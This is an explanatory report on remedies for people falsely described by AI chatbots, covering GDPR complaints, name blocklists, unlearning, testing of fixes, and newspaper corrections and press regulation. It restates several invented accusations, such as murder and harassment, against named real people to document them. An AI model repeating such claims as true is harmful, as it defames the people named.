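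Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen does have three sons, and the answer correctly named Trondheim as his home town, which would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. noyb (2025) then filed a complaint with Norway's regulator, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune its model (train it further on selected examples) until its results about him were accurate.

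The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that its journalists tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce the accusation. This is weak evidence about the original answer, because ChatGPT had since begun searching the web when users asked about people. A better reason for caution is that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb published only a screenshot of the accusation. noyb says that the false answer also appeared in other accounts, but has not published the evidence. Nothing suggests that Holmen mentioned a murder himself, but only the complete chat could show whether he did.

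Neither complaint has produced a decision. The GDPR normally gives cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office, which for OpenAI is Ireland. noyb objected that the Dublin office was a formality, with 22 staff on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer service, but both cases went to the Irish regulator. noyb's log of the birthday case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the case reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as pending in October 2026, two years and five months after filing. According to noyb, Holmen's case was also pending in November.

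The same rule about jurisdiction undid Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March because Ireland had become the lead regulator in February 2024, more than eight months before the Italian decision. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The fine concerned matters such as the legal basis for training, privacy information, age checks and an unreported data breach, not false answers. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian decision was the only final enforcement decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch. The commentary adds that Italy's temporary ban in 2023 had more effect than the fine, because within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training.

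An Irish case helps explain why OpenAI finds it hard even to locate someone's data. In 2023 a person complained to the Dutch regulator after asking OpenAI for a copy of any of their personal data used in training. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that its training data is unstructured and has no index by person. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no match for the complainant's, but it could not find every passage about them. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The Commission treated the complaint as settled when the person did not reply to its last message, although they had earlier told OpenAI that they were dissatisfied.

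OpenAI and noyb also disagree about what has to be accurate. noyb argues that the law covers data inside the system as much as data in the answers, so hiding a false claim is not enough. OpenAI replies that its models do not store copies of what they learned. This disagreement probably matters less to Holmen than to lawyers. He has most of what he needs if nobody reads the accusation again, and neither he nor a regulator could find it by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up the model. But a false claim that the company has only hidden can reappear if a filter fails or another product uses the same model without it. Correction should therefore be judged by the answers people receive, in every product and over time.

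Canadian regulators came fairly close to this view. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), published with three provincial regulators, found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about them. The federal commissioner then accepted OpenAI's newer measures as adequate and declared that part of the complaint conditionally resolved. The regulators did not assess the later models, so the commissioner's conclusion relies largely on OpenAI's own account. That account is still the most detailed public description of how an AI company handles correction requests.

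### Changing what the system reads

When a false claim comes from a web page, the easiest remedy is for the publisher to correct the page. The publisher can change only the false claim, and the edit reaches every company's search-based product, which no single AI company's change can do. The correction lasts as long as the page stays corrected. However, other sites may have copied the old text, and a model that learned it in training can still reproduce it when answering without searching.

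An AI company can also steer its system towards better sources. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when someone requests a correction, it can nudge its models to search the web for any prompt about that person and use what they find in the answer. In its own tests of GPT-5-Thinking, the hallucination rate on requests for short biographies of notable people was 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it. Notable people have plenty of reliable pages about them. An ordinary person may have none, and a search for their name may find a namesake's crimes, much as Google's software did with Ashley MacIsaac.

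According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT stopped falsely describing Holmen as a murderer after it began looking people up online, so search seems to have worked in his case. A search for his name now probably finds articles about the false accusation, which means an accurate answer may still mention murder. Search also helps only when the system uses it, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that ChatGPT does not always do so.

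### Blocking a statement or a name

A block leaves the model unchanged. Separate software checks the user's question, the model's draft answer or both, and stops the answer if it finds something on a list. Because this software is outside the model, it can stay in place when the company replaces the model.

The narrowest correction blocks a single detail. OpenAI says it can now keep one false detail about a public figure out of ChatGPT's answers while allowing accurate ones. This would have given Schrems a much better option, since ChatGPT could have left out his birthday and still discussed his work. Deciding what counts as the same statement is difficult. A filter that looks for the words "life sentence" misses "will die in prison". Blocking any sentence that links Holmen with murder catches more wordings, but it also blocks the true statement that ChatGPT falsely accused him of murder.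 The Canadian regulators welcomed the tool without testing how often it makes either mistake.

OpenAI said that if it cannot correct an inaccuracy about someone who is not a public figure, it adds verified personal information, such as the person's name, to a blocklist, and that ChatGPT then does not answer questions about that name or display it.

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT refused to write certain names. TechSpot listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, Guido Scorza and David Mayer, whose name ChatGPT had by then started writing again. Hood, an Australian mayor, exposed a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT had claimed that he went to prison for it. It had also accused Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a journalist who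 investigated the filter dated it to Hood's settlement with OpenAI in April 2023.

These blocks affected people who had never complained. 404 Media found that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, made ChatGPT stop with an error. An accountant called David Faber could not have used it to proofread a letter with his signature, and a teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have pasted in a class list. ChatGPT also could not write about any of the many people named David Mayer, including a dead professor whose case the Deccan Herald described.

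The blocks also applied only to the consumer ChatGPT apps, not to the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software (Willison, 2024). So a recruiter who got an error after typing Turley's name into ChatGPT could still have received the harassment story from another company's product built on the same model.

OpenAI now acts on a correction request only if it can verify that the information relates to the person asking. This protects other people with the same name, but someone with a common name may get neither a correction nor a block. OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators no figures on how often this happens. Blocking a name only when it appears with other details, such as a town and a profession, would help many of these people, but it would miss an answer that gave the name and the accusation without those details.

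### Changing the model

Model editing is meant to change one fact inside a model. Researchers find which of the model's numbers contribute most to a particular statement, such as where someone was born, and calculate a small adjustment that makes a different answer more likely. But the same numbers also contribute to other statements, so an edit can change facts that nobody meant to change. It may also fail when a user words the question differently. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns of incomplete removal and damage to unrelated abilities, and concludes that more safeguards are needed before anyone relies on editing to remove information.

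Fine-tuning is less precise because it adjusts the model through examples, and the training procedure determines which numbers change. OpenAI says it may try fine-tuning before using a block. The Canadian regulators accepted that it could be almost impossible to guarantee that ChatGPT would never repeat a claim shown to be false.

Unlearning instead aims to make a model behave as if it had never read a particular text. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) divides the methods into exact ones, which come with formal guarantees, and empirical ones, which adjust the finished model and rely on tests to show that it has forgotten the text. It calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large models. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) pursues exact deletion in models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but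 the largest commercial models are much bigger. OpenAI says it cannot yet reverse training, because each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones and it has no record of which text changed which number.

It is also hard to tell whether empirical unlearning has worked, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues. A model that no longer gives a fact when asked directly may still reveal it when asked in a different way. Testers can look for hidden traces by training the model a little further to see whether the fact returns, but the extra training may simply teach it the fact again. An AI company would also have to repeat the unlearning as new requests came in, a problem that *FIT to Forget* (2026) addresses.

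Even perfect unlearning would do little for many of the people in these disputes. The murder accusation against Holmen had no known source for a model to forget, since noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting his name with a murder. MacIsaac's and Jeffery Battle's problems came from articles that were presumably accurate about somebody else, and making a model forget those would remove true information about real crimes. Unlearning is most useful when the model has learned a false article, or a true but private one.

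Retraining means building a new model from data that leaves out the disputed text. noyb regards it as the only way to be sure that false data has gone. It is far too expensive to do for one complaint, but companies train new models anyway and can apply the accumulated requests each time. OpenAI says it filters verified personal information out of future training runs and masks many names and phone numbers in the web pages it collects. This clearly helps privacy, but the effect on accuracy is less certain, because models tend to invent more about people who appear rarely in their training data. If the training data doesn't mention Holmen, nothing in it links him to murder, but nothing contradicts such a claim either, so the model also needs to be trained to say that it doesn't know him.

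### Withdrawing the model

In the autumn of 2025, Google responded to a complaint by removing a whole model, Gemma, from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. According to Fortune (2025), US senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma, which is meant for developers, made up a sexual assault allegation against her and supported it with links to fake news articles. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions, which Google had never intended.

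Everyone who used Gemma on that site lost it, and presumably almost none of them had asked about Blackburn. Yet the model itself was unchanged. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use it through Google's API. Because Google publishes Gemma for anyone to download, copies also remained on other people's computers, and any product built on one of them could still have produced the allegation. In a press release of 21 November, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Blackburn complained that Google had failed to respond meaningfully. Withdrawing a product is reasonable if it is generally unfit for factual questions, but it is a poor way to correct one claim about one person.

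### Checking that a fix works

An affected party learns very little from asking the question once after the company reports a fix and getting a harmless answer. If a false accusation appeared in one answer out of twenty before the fix, someone who asked ten times would have a 60% chance of never seeing it, even if the company had done nothing. A proper check needs many answers.

If the company asks its system 300 questions about the person and finds no false answers, it can be 95% confident that the remaining error rate is below about 1%. A system that still produced the claim 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of giving 300 clean answers in a row. For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean answers.

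The number of false answers a 1% error rate produces depends on how many questions people ask. If users ask 5,000 questions a month about a well-known musician, a rate just under 1% could still mean up to about 50 false answers a month. The real number could be zero, since the test gives only an upper limit. The company would need 3,000 clean answers to lower that limit to about five a month. For a plumber whom ten people look up each month, 300 clean answers are enough.

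The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble those that users ask. Asking 300 versions of "Who is Joe Smith?" does not show how the system would answer "Has Joe Smith been to prison?", which a nervous customer might type. The company should take the wording from its logs where it can, include the question in the original complaint, and test each product and language separately. It must also make sure the system composes a new answer each time, because 300 copies of one stored answer count as a single test.

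A company would probably use another AI model to check the answers. If that model missed half of the false claims, finding none in 300 answers would only support an upper limit of about 2% on the rate of false claims. People should therefore check a sample of the answers, including some false ones planted to test the model.

The company should also test before making the fix, if the claim still appears. If the claim appeared in only one answer out of 200 before the fix, there would be a 22% chance of 300 clean answers even if nothing had been fixed. Knowing the earlier rate makes it possible to tell a successful fix from chance. An earlier test would have been useful in the Munich case, where Google attributed the disappearance of the false text to a machine-learning update. A claim that disappears because of one update could also come back with the next.

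Corrections need to be tested again on every new model version. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and told the Canadian regulators that it had not used either as the basis for its current models. Any fine-tuning that corrected a claim about someone in those two models would therefore have been lost. Accuracy also varies between models. In OpenAI's test of questions about people, without web search, it ranged from 15.5% for one model to 70% for another. A filter outside the model may remain in place after the change, but the new model might phrase the old accusation in a way that the filter misses, or invent a different one.

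Retesting would not cost much. The company could save the questions from each successful complaint and run them automatically before it releases a new model, much as software companies rerun old tests to make sure an update has not brought back a bug. Answers based on web search need more frequent checks because they can change whenever web content changes.

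## Newspaper corrections and the right of reply

A technical fix changes an AI system's later answers, usually without any sign that earlier ones were wrong. Good newspapers tell readers when they correct an error. Greg Brock, then the New York Times editor in charge of corrections, said in *How to handle online news corrections* that his paper would "never change a factual error online without telling readers". Staff at the Times and the Guardian have described their procedures in detail, mostly between 2007 and 2020, so some specifics may have changed.

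### How a corrections desk works

Anyone can report an error to either newspaper, even if the article doesn't mention them. OpenAI accepts removal requests only from the person concerned or a representative. Fred Riehl quickly established that ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters was false, but he could not have made a removal request on Walters's behalf.

At the Guardian, complaints go to the readers' editor, a post the paper created in 1997. *Witness Statement of Chris Elliott* (Elliott, 2011), written for a public inquiry into the British press, describes how Elliott did the job. He or a colleague decided whether a complaint deserved investigation and passed it to the journalist. If the journalist admitted the error, the paper amended the online article, added a footnote explaining the change and listed it in a corrections column. If the journalist disagreed, Elliott asked for a detailed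 defence that cited sources, and tried to verify those sources himself. He then put his findings to the complainant, who could send more evidence. Anyone still dissatisfied could go to an outside ombudsman or the press regulator.

The most useful step for AI complaints is letting the complainant see the defence and answer it. If an AI system confused a man with a criminal, he could often end the dispute by giving his age, provided the company showed him the article it relied on.

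Elliott, the Guardian's readers' editor, answered to the Scott Trust, which owns the paper, and not to its editor. The Guardian's *Readers' editor terms of reference* (2009) allowed only a vote of the Trust to remove him during his two-year term. The Sunday Times had a weaker arrangement. Its editor, John Witherow, told the Leveson Inquiry that his ombudsman was "quasi-independent because he works for me" (*Afternoon Hearing on 17 January 2012*). Even the Guardian's terms did not let the readers' editor order a correction that might prejudice the paper's defence in a lawsuit. An AI company shouldn't copy that exception, because the worst false claims are the most likely to involve lawyers.

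At the Times, Brock and an assistant judged whether a report had merit and sent it to the department that knew the subject. If the paper was wrong, it added a note to the online article and printed a correction on page two, where it has collected its corrections since 1972, according to the Online News Association's *Corrections*. The Associated Press requires the label "correction" and forbids euphemisms such as "fixes" or "clarifies" (Concord Monitor, 2025). Some newsrooms avoid repeating the error, but Brock thought a serious one had to be restated. If the Times had wrongly reported a murder conviction, the correction would make clear that there had been none, since a note mentioning only "an error about a local man" would not clear his name.

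The Times also has a sensible way to deal with old reports that were true when it published them. Brock described in Nieman Reports how a man who couldn't find work complained about a 1987 article on his arrest for bank robbery, because prosecutors had dropped the charges. If someone provides official documentation, the Times adds a note about the outcome to such articles. But it refused to change a reader's wedding announcement after her divorce.

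Since 2007, the New York Times has kept a database of its corrections. Editors record who spotted each error, who made it, what kind it was and how to avoid another. The paper developed the database after its reporter Jayson Blair was found to have invented and plagiarised stories. Greg Brock told iMediaEthics in *Greg Brock talks about new NY Times correction database* that Blair had received about 50 corrections across several departments, and that nobody had added them up. Google could make the same mistake because it requires a separate notice for each product. Staff who handle complaints about AI Overviews might not know that Gemini has generated accusations against the same person.

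Corrections desks handle small, clear errors best. In October 2019 Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, published a column pointing out that a front-page New York Times story had misdated a threat by Joe Biden to withhold loan guarantees from Ukraine. CJR's *The Times corrects factual errors. What about bigger controversies?* (2020) recounts how the Times corrected the date about six weeks later, after Kessler's complaints on Twitter went viral. The Times replied that nobody there had known earlier. Its standards editor conceded that articles that leave a wrong impression don't fit the corrections format well. The paper handles those through editors' notes, which can take months.

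### How few errors reach the desk

For a 2005 study, the journalism professor Scott Maier sent 4,800 local articles from 14 American newspapers to people they cited, and asked those people to mark anything wrong. They found errors in 61% of the stories, according to Stray. That figure seems to include complaints about matters such as emphasis, because *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, reports factual errors in 48% of American stories and 60% of Swiss ones.

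Maier then studied how often newspapers corrected their errors. According to Slate, he surveyed 3,600 people with first-hand knowledge of the events in a story for a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers. About 69% replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of the stories they checked. The newspapers had corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories, less than 2%.

Only 130 of these people had asked for a correction, and only four corrections resulted. Even if the newspapers had agreed to every request, they would have corrected only about one flawed story in ten. Maier took the respondents' word for what was wrong, and some of them were surely mistaken or complaining about trifles, but mistaken respondents are unlikely to explain a gap this large. He thought correcting every error was neither plausible nor necessarily desirable (Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors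 in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007)). In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman found hundreds of unanswered correction requests, a few of them from 2004, as Maier recounted that year.

No one appears to have repeated the correction survey. Haslam, Harshman and Prasad, in *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times*, studied the newspaper's Covid-19 coverage, but published corrections don't include the errors a newspaper missed. Correcting articles online has become easier since 2007, so the correction rate may well be higher now.

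Only about one in ten of the people who found errors for Maier asked for a correction, even though they could read the article and knew which newspaper to call. People misrepresented by an AI answer usually haven't seen it. The number of complaints an AI company receives is therefore a poor measure of how many people its system misrepresents, and the company would have to look for errors itself. Maier's method would suit this, because people can mark errors in AI answers about themselves as they did in newspaper articles.

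### Whether corrections change minds

In one psychology experiment, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentions paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one says the cupboard was empty. Many readers remember the correction but still blame the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In experiments of this kind, a retraction alone typically only halves the number of times people refer to the false detail.

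*How to Unring the Bell*, a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, combined the results of many experiments and found that corrections had a moderate average effect on belief. The correlation was r = 0.35, where 0 means no effect and 1 a perfect one. If half of all participants believed a false claim, an effect of this size would mean that about 33% of those who saw a correction believed it, compared with 67% of those who didn't. For real-world claims, as opposed to ones invented for an experiment, the correlation was only 0.14, or about 43% compared with 57%.

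Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, measured how much a false claim still influences people after it has been corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the remaining influence was r = –0.05, where the minus sign means that the correction did not fully remove the claim's effect. This corresponds to a gap of about five percentage points between people who saw the claim and its correction and people who never saw the claim. The average remaining influence is small and, because the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), might be close to zero.

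Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they give a coherent account and come from the source of the error, and worse when that source seemed credible, had repeated the claim or took a long time to correct it. This is a good argument for the AI company issuing the correction itself, and quickly. The Munich publishers waited 22 days just for Google to ask for more information.

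Researchers disagree about whether corrections work. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, combined 205 results from 60,861 people and found that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Another group disputed this in 2025, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied. The disagreement probably matters less for redress than it seems to, because people often have political or personal reasons to hold on to a belief about vaccines, but few have any reason to keep believing that a plumber they have never met went to prison.

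Even when readers believe a correction, the original accusation can still damage the person's reputation. In experiments by the political scientist Emily Thorson, people read an accusation against a fictional politician, followed by a correction. They accepted that the accusation was false but still thought less of him than people who had never read it. First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation* uses Thorson's phrase "belief echoes" for such after-effects. A landlord who knows that an accusation against a prospective tenant is false may still prefer another applicant. This is one reason why someone may still need compensation after a correction.

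All of these experiments showed the correction to the people who had read the falsehood, which newspapers rarely manage. Craig Silverman, who has long tracked media errors, notes that readers seldom go back to an article they have finished. Researchers who recorded Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election found that fact-checks of fake news almost never reached the people who had read it. Reach therefore matters more than wording. If 1,000 people read an accusation and 50 of them see a correction that convinces everyone who reads it, 50 people are convinced. A correction that convinced only half of its readers but reached 500 would convince 250.

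### The right of reply in France, Germany and the United States

Some countries let people reply to a newspaper in its own pages. Unlike a correction ordered by a press regulator, a reply doesn't require the newspaper to have made an error, and the affected party writes the text.

France has the broader right. Under the press law of 1881, anyone a newspaper names or identifies has three months to demand free space for a reply. A daily has to print the reply within three days of receiving it, in the same place and type as the article. The reply can be as long as the article, up to 200 lines, or 50 lines if the article is shorter than that. The person doesn't need to show that the article contained an error, or even that it was unfavourable. A 2004 law created a similar right for online publications.

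In Germany, state press laws give individuals and organisations the right to a counterstatement (*Gegendarstellung*), but only against factual claims, and the counterstatement must also keep to facts. Neither side has to prove its version, although a court will refuse a counterstatement that is obviously untrue. The newspaper must print the text unaltered and with comparable prominence, which can mean on the front page, but it can add that it stands by its report.

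The US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida right-of-reply law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The 1913 law required newspapers that attacked a political candidate to print the candidate's reply, free and as conspicuously as the attack. The Herald had attacked Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for Florida's legislature, in two editorials and refused to print his replies. The court held that the law penalised newspapers for what they published, since a reply costs money and takes space from other material, and an editor might avoid controversy to escape that penalty. It also held that the law interfered with editors' choice of what to print, which would have been unconstitutional even if replies had cost nothing.

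The first reason is weaker for a chatbot, which has no page limit. The second applies if AI answers count as the company's protected speech, which American courts have not settled. Justice William Brennan wrote separately in *Tornillo* that the ruling did not concern laws that let people who have proved a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. An American law requiring AI companies to publish corrections would therefore be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it applied only to claims that someone had proved false.

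### A right of reply for chatbots

For an AI system, a right of reply would mean attaching a short statement to later answers, such as "Ms Weber disputes this and states that she has never lost her licence". The company could do this within days, without deciding who was telling the truth or removing true information. Sergii Grybniak, whose dispute is about the difference between a regulator's accusation and a court's finding, could explain that difference to readers in two sentences.

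Deciding which answers should carry a reply is difficult. If an accusation appears in one answer out of 200 and the AI company attaches the reply to all of them, 199 users will learn of an accusation that their answers would not have mentioned. The company should therefore attach the reply only when the accusation appears, but software that can recognise the accusation can also remove it. A reply is useful when the claim has a credible source and the company intends to keep it, but makes little sense for an invented claim, which the company should simply stop making.

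The French right of reply would be unworkable for AI systems, because they mention enormous numbers of people every day and each could demand space without alleging an error. Businesses would also use it for advertising. The German limits are better. A reply should address a specific factual claim, keep to facts and be short, and the AI company should be free to add that it stands by the source. The system should show the reply word for word, because a paraphrase could introduce a new error.

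Even with these limits, a dishonest builder could attach a denial to every accurate report of his fraud conviction. The company should be able to refuse a reply that a court record contradicts. In other disputes, readers would have to weigh a source against a denial, as they already do with newspapers.

### Telling the users who read the false claim

A newspaper can't find out who read a particular article, but an AI company can often find out who received a false claim, because it stores chats under users' accounts. It could search those chats for the claim and put a message in each affected one: "An answer here on 3 March wrongly stated that this man had a conviction for assault. We confused him with someone else." This correction would come from the source of the error and reach the people who were misled, without repeating the claim to anyone new.

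Under American credit reporting law, after an agency deletes an inaccurate item, the person can ask it to notify anyone they name who received the old report in the past six months, or two years if the report was for a job. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell each recipient of personal data about a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. No court appears to have decided whether a person who reads a chatbot's answer is such a recipient. Online platforms have also contacted users about what they had seen. In 2018 Twitter said it was notifying 677,775 people in the United States who had followed or engaged with accounts linked to a Russian propaganda operation.

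Privacy is the most serious objection to sending users corrections. A woman who asked about a violent partner might share a tablet with him, and an email or pop-up could reveal that she had asked. The correction should therefore appear only inside the original chat. As with a search of the logs, the affected party should learn only the number of users. The company should not recover chats that users have deleted, even though some readers will then never see the correction. It also can't reach people who used AI search without signing in, who may well be most of the readers of some AI Overviews.

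The message also repeats the accusation. Psychologists once worried that repeating a falsehood to correct it would strengthen belief in it, but later experiments have mostly found otherwise, and a clear reminder of the false claim can even help. Some recipients will have forgotten the claim or, like Riehl, never believed it, so it is better not to contact them about a trivial error.

The main cost would be checking the matches, since automatic messages are cheap to send. A search for "Joe Smith" and "assault" will also find chats about a Joe Smith who really did assault someone, and telling those users that he didn't would misinform them. Staff would need to check a sample of matches before the company sent anything, and more than a sample if the name were common. Companies could limit this work by notifying users only about serious claims, such as crimes, professional misconduct or insolvency,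 that they have established are false.

Companies will probably worry that notifying readers of a false answer would expose them to libel claims, because each notice would be an admission and a claimant could use the number of notices to show how many people read the statement. Many American states already limit the damages a newspaper has to pay if it promptly publishes a retraction. Extending that protection to AI companies that notify readers would give them a reason to do so.

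## Press regulators

When a newspaper refuses to correct an error, the person it wrote about can often complain to a press council or other press regulator. Sweden's press founded one of the first in 1916, and Germany's followed in 1956. The industry usually runs these bodies itself, because a government with the power to punish newspapers for errors might also punish them for criticism. The drawback is that newspapers fund the body that judges them.

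Britain's press regulator, the Press Complaints Commission, lost its credibility in 2011, when the public learned how widely the News of the World had hacked people's phones. The Commission had looked into hacking two years earlier and found little wrong. In 2012 a public inquiry led by the judge Brian Leveson recommended a self-regulator independent of politicians and editors, with an official body to check its standards. A royal charter created that body, the Press Recognition Panel, in 2014. But most large publishers joined the new Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never applied for recognition. Street, Harker and Cross, in *Why Have the Leveson Inquiry's Recommendations not Been Implemented in Full?*, call this choice "a modified form of the discredited Press Complaints Commission". The Panel has recognised a much smaller regulator, Impress.

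### How IPSO handles a complaint about accuracy

Suppose a local newspaper wrongly reports that a builder has gone bankrupt, confusing him with another man of the same name. Under IPSO's *Our complaints process*, the builder has four months from publication to complain, or up to twelve if the article is still on the newspaper's website. IPSO first considers whether the article might have breached the Editors' Code. Because the article is about him, IPSO will always reply, normally within 15 days. Someone who complains about an article that isn't about them may get no reply, and if they hear nothing within 21 days, IPSO has closed the complaint. Either complainant can ask for a review within 35 days.

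If a complaint raises a possible breach, IPSO normally sends it to the editor, and the complainant and editor have up to 28 days to settle it. IPSO says editors can offer remedies that it cannot order, such as an apology, removal of the article, a letter from the builder or fresh coverage. The editor can also delete the error from the newspaper's internal archive, which helps stop reporters from copying it into later stories.

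If the builder and the newspaper can't agree, an IPSO complaints officer questions both sides, who normally have seven days to reply. The officer also tries to mediate if both sides want this. If mediation fails, the case goes to the Complaints Committee, which can rely only on material that both sides have seen.

The committee then applies Clause 1 of the Code, on accuracy. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* summarises the clause as requiring journalists to take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. A newspaper can breach one of these duties without breaching the other. If nobody checked the builder's date of birth, the newspaper failed to take care. If an official record had misled a careful reporter, the newspaper might breach the Code only if it then refused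 to correct the story.

If the committee upholds the complaint, it can require a correction or an adjudication, which is a published ruling against the newspaper. The committee decides the wording, size and placement. The builder can't appeal just because he disagrees with the result, but he has 14 days to ask an independent reviewer to examine whether the process was flawed. The reviewer can make the committee reconsider.

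A correction can be narrowly worded. In September 2026 the trade magazine Press Gazette had to correct its report that a man named Binley had admitted a sexual offence during a council meeting. The correction said that the report "did not make clear that Mr Binley disputes this claim", that he denies making any such admission, and that IPSO had upheld his complaint. It did not say whether he had made the admission. The correction published Binley's denial, much as a right of reply would have, but it also repeated the accusation.

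Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* gives the latest annual figures. IPSO received 6,534 complaints and investigated 555. Of those, 193 ended in a settlement, the committee upheld 53 and rejected 62, and complainants abandoned 56. The other 191 duplicated a "lead" complaint about the same material. Complaints about a possible breach took 81 days on average, but that includes cases that ended early, so a contested ruling takes longer. The campaigners Sparkes and Chivers (2026) estimate in *Untrusted and unaccountable* that a contested ruling takes five to six months.

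### The Telegraph's missing family

On 25 May 2025 the Telegraph published an online article about a couple who earned £345,000 a year and had to cut back on holidays because of private school fees. The photographs were stock images, and the newspaper could not verify the details, so it withdrew the article and apologised to its readers. It denied speculation that AI had written the story.

Ian Fraser, who was not the subject of the article, complained to IPSO. IPSO lets anyone complain about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact, which was useful here because the family may not exist. According to IPSO, the Telegraph accepted that it had not taken due care but argued that it had corrected the error promptly and prominently. Press Gazette's *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* reports that the newspaper blamed a failure to make checks before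 publication.

The committee upheld the complaint despite the apology. The humour site The Poke (2026) reprinted the end of the ruling, which required the Telegraph to publish the adjudication as a separate article, link to it from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours, and add a link to its earlier apology. Anyone could check whether the newspaper had complied, but a reader of the original article who didn't visit the homepage that day could easily have missed the ruling.

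IPSO did not have to prove that software wrote the article, because a newspaper must check a story whoever or whatever wrote it. Steigenberger, IPSO's standards policy officer, explains that the Code applies to all published content, whatever tools a newsroom uses, and that the publisher is always responsible. So a newspaper that printed ChatGPT's claim about Mark Walters could not have defended itself by blaming ChatGPT. But IPSO would have had no power over ChatGPT, because IPSO deals only with its members. IPSO's *How to complain* lists what it covers, including articles, podcasts, members' social media posts and reader comments that members have had a chance to moderate. An AI summary on a newspaper's own site would probably count as its editorial material, but a Google summary of the same article would not.

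### Impress, Sweden and Germany

Membership is voluntary in all four of these systems, and they differ mainly in who pays and what happens to a newspaper that loses.

| Regulator | Members | Main funding | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPSO | Most large British newspaper groups | Member publishers | Fine of up to £1 million, never used |
| Impress | Mostly small and local British publishers | A charitable trust | Fine of up to 1% of turnover |
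| Sweden's Media Ombudsman and Media Ethics Council | Most newspapers and magazines, and some broadcasters | Media industry organisations | Publishing the ruling and paying a modest fee |
| German Press Council | Most newspapers and magazines | Publishers' and journalists' associations, with a federal grant | Public reprimand, which members promise to print |

Impress's arbitrators can decide legal claims such as libel at no charge to the claimant, and the publisher has to accept the result. This would have suited many of the people in the AI lawsuits. IPSO also has an arbitration scheme, but Impress must offer low-cost arbitration to keep its recognition under the royal charter. The Panel periodically checks that Impress still meets the charter's criteria, most recently in its *2025 Cyclical Review of IMPRESS* (2025).

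Few newspapers have joined Impress. An older report, Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive*, counted 109 publishers and 193 titles, none of them major. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would have encouraged others to join, because publishers outside a recognised regulator could have had to pay the other side's legal costs even when they won. Newspapers called this blackmail, and no government brought the section into force. Street and colleagues recount that the Media Act 2024 repealed it.

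In Sweden, complaints go first to one person, the Media Ombudsman, who can drop a case, persuade the newspaper to publish a correction or reply, or refer the case to the Media Ethics Council. A judge chairs the council, and its members include both the public and people from the media. The industry pays for the system, but publishers don't choose the ombudsman alone, because the head of the bar association sits on the selection committee.

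The German Press Council has no members from outside the industry. Two publishers' associations and two journalists' unions fill its complaints committees, so readers who complain depend on journalists being willing to judge other newsrooms harshly. The council regularly issues public reprimands, but it cannot force a newspaper to print them, and the tabloid Bild has left some unprinted.

### The criticism of IPSO

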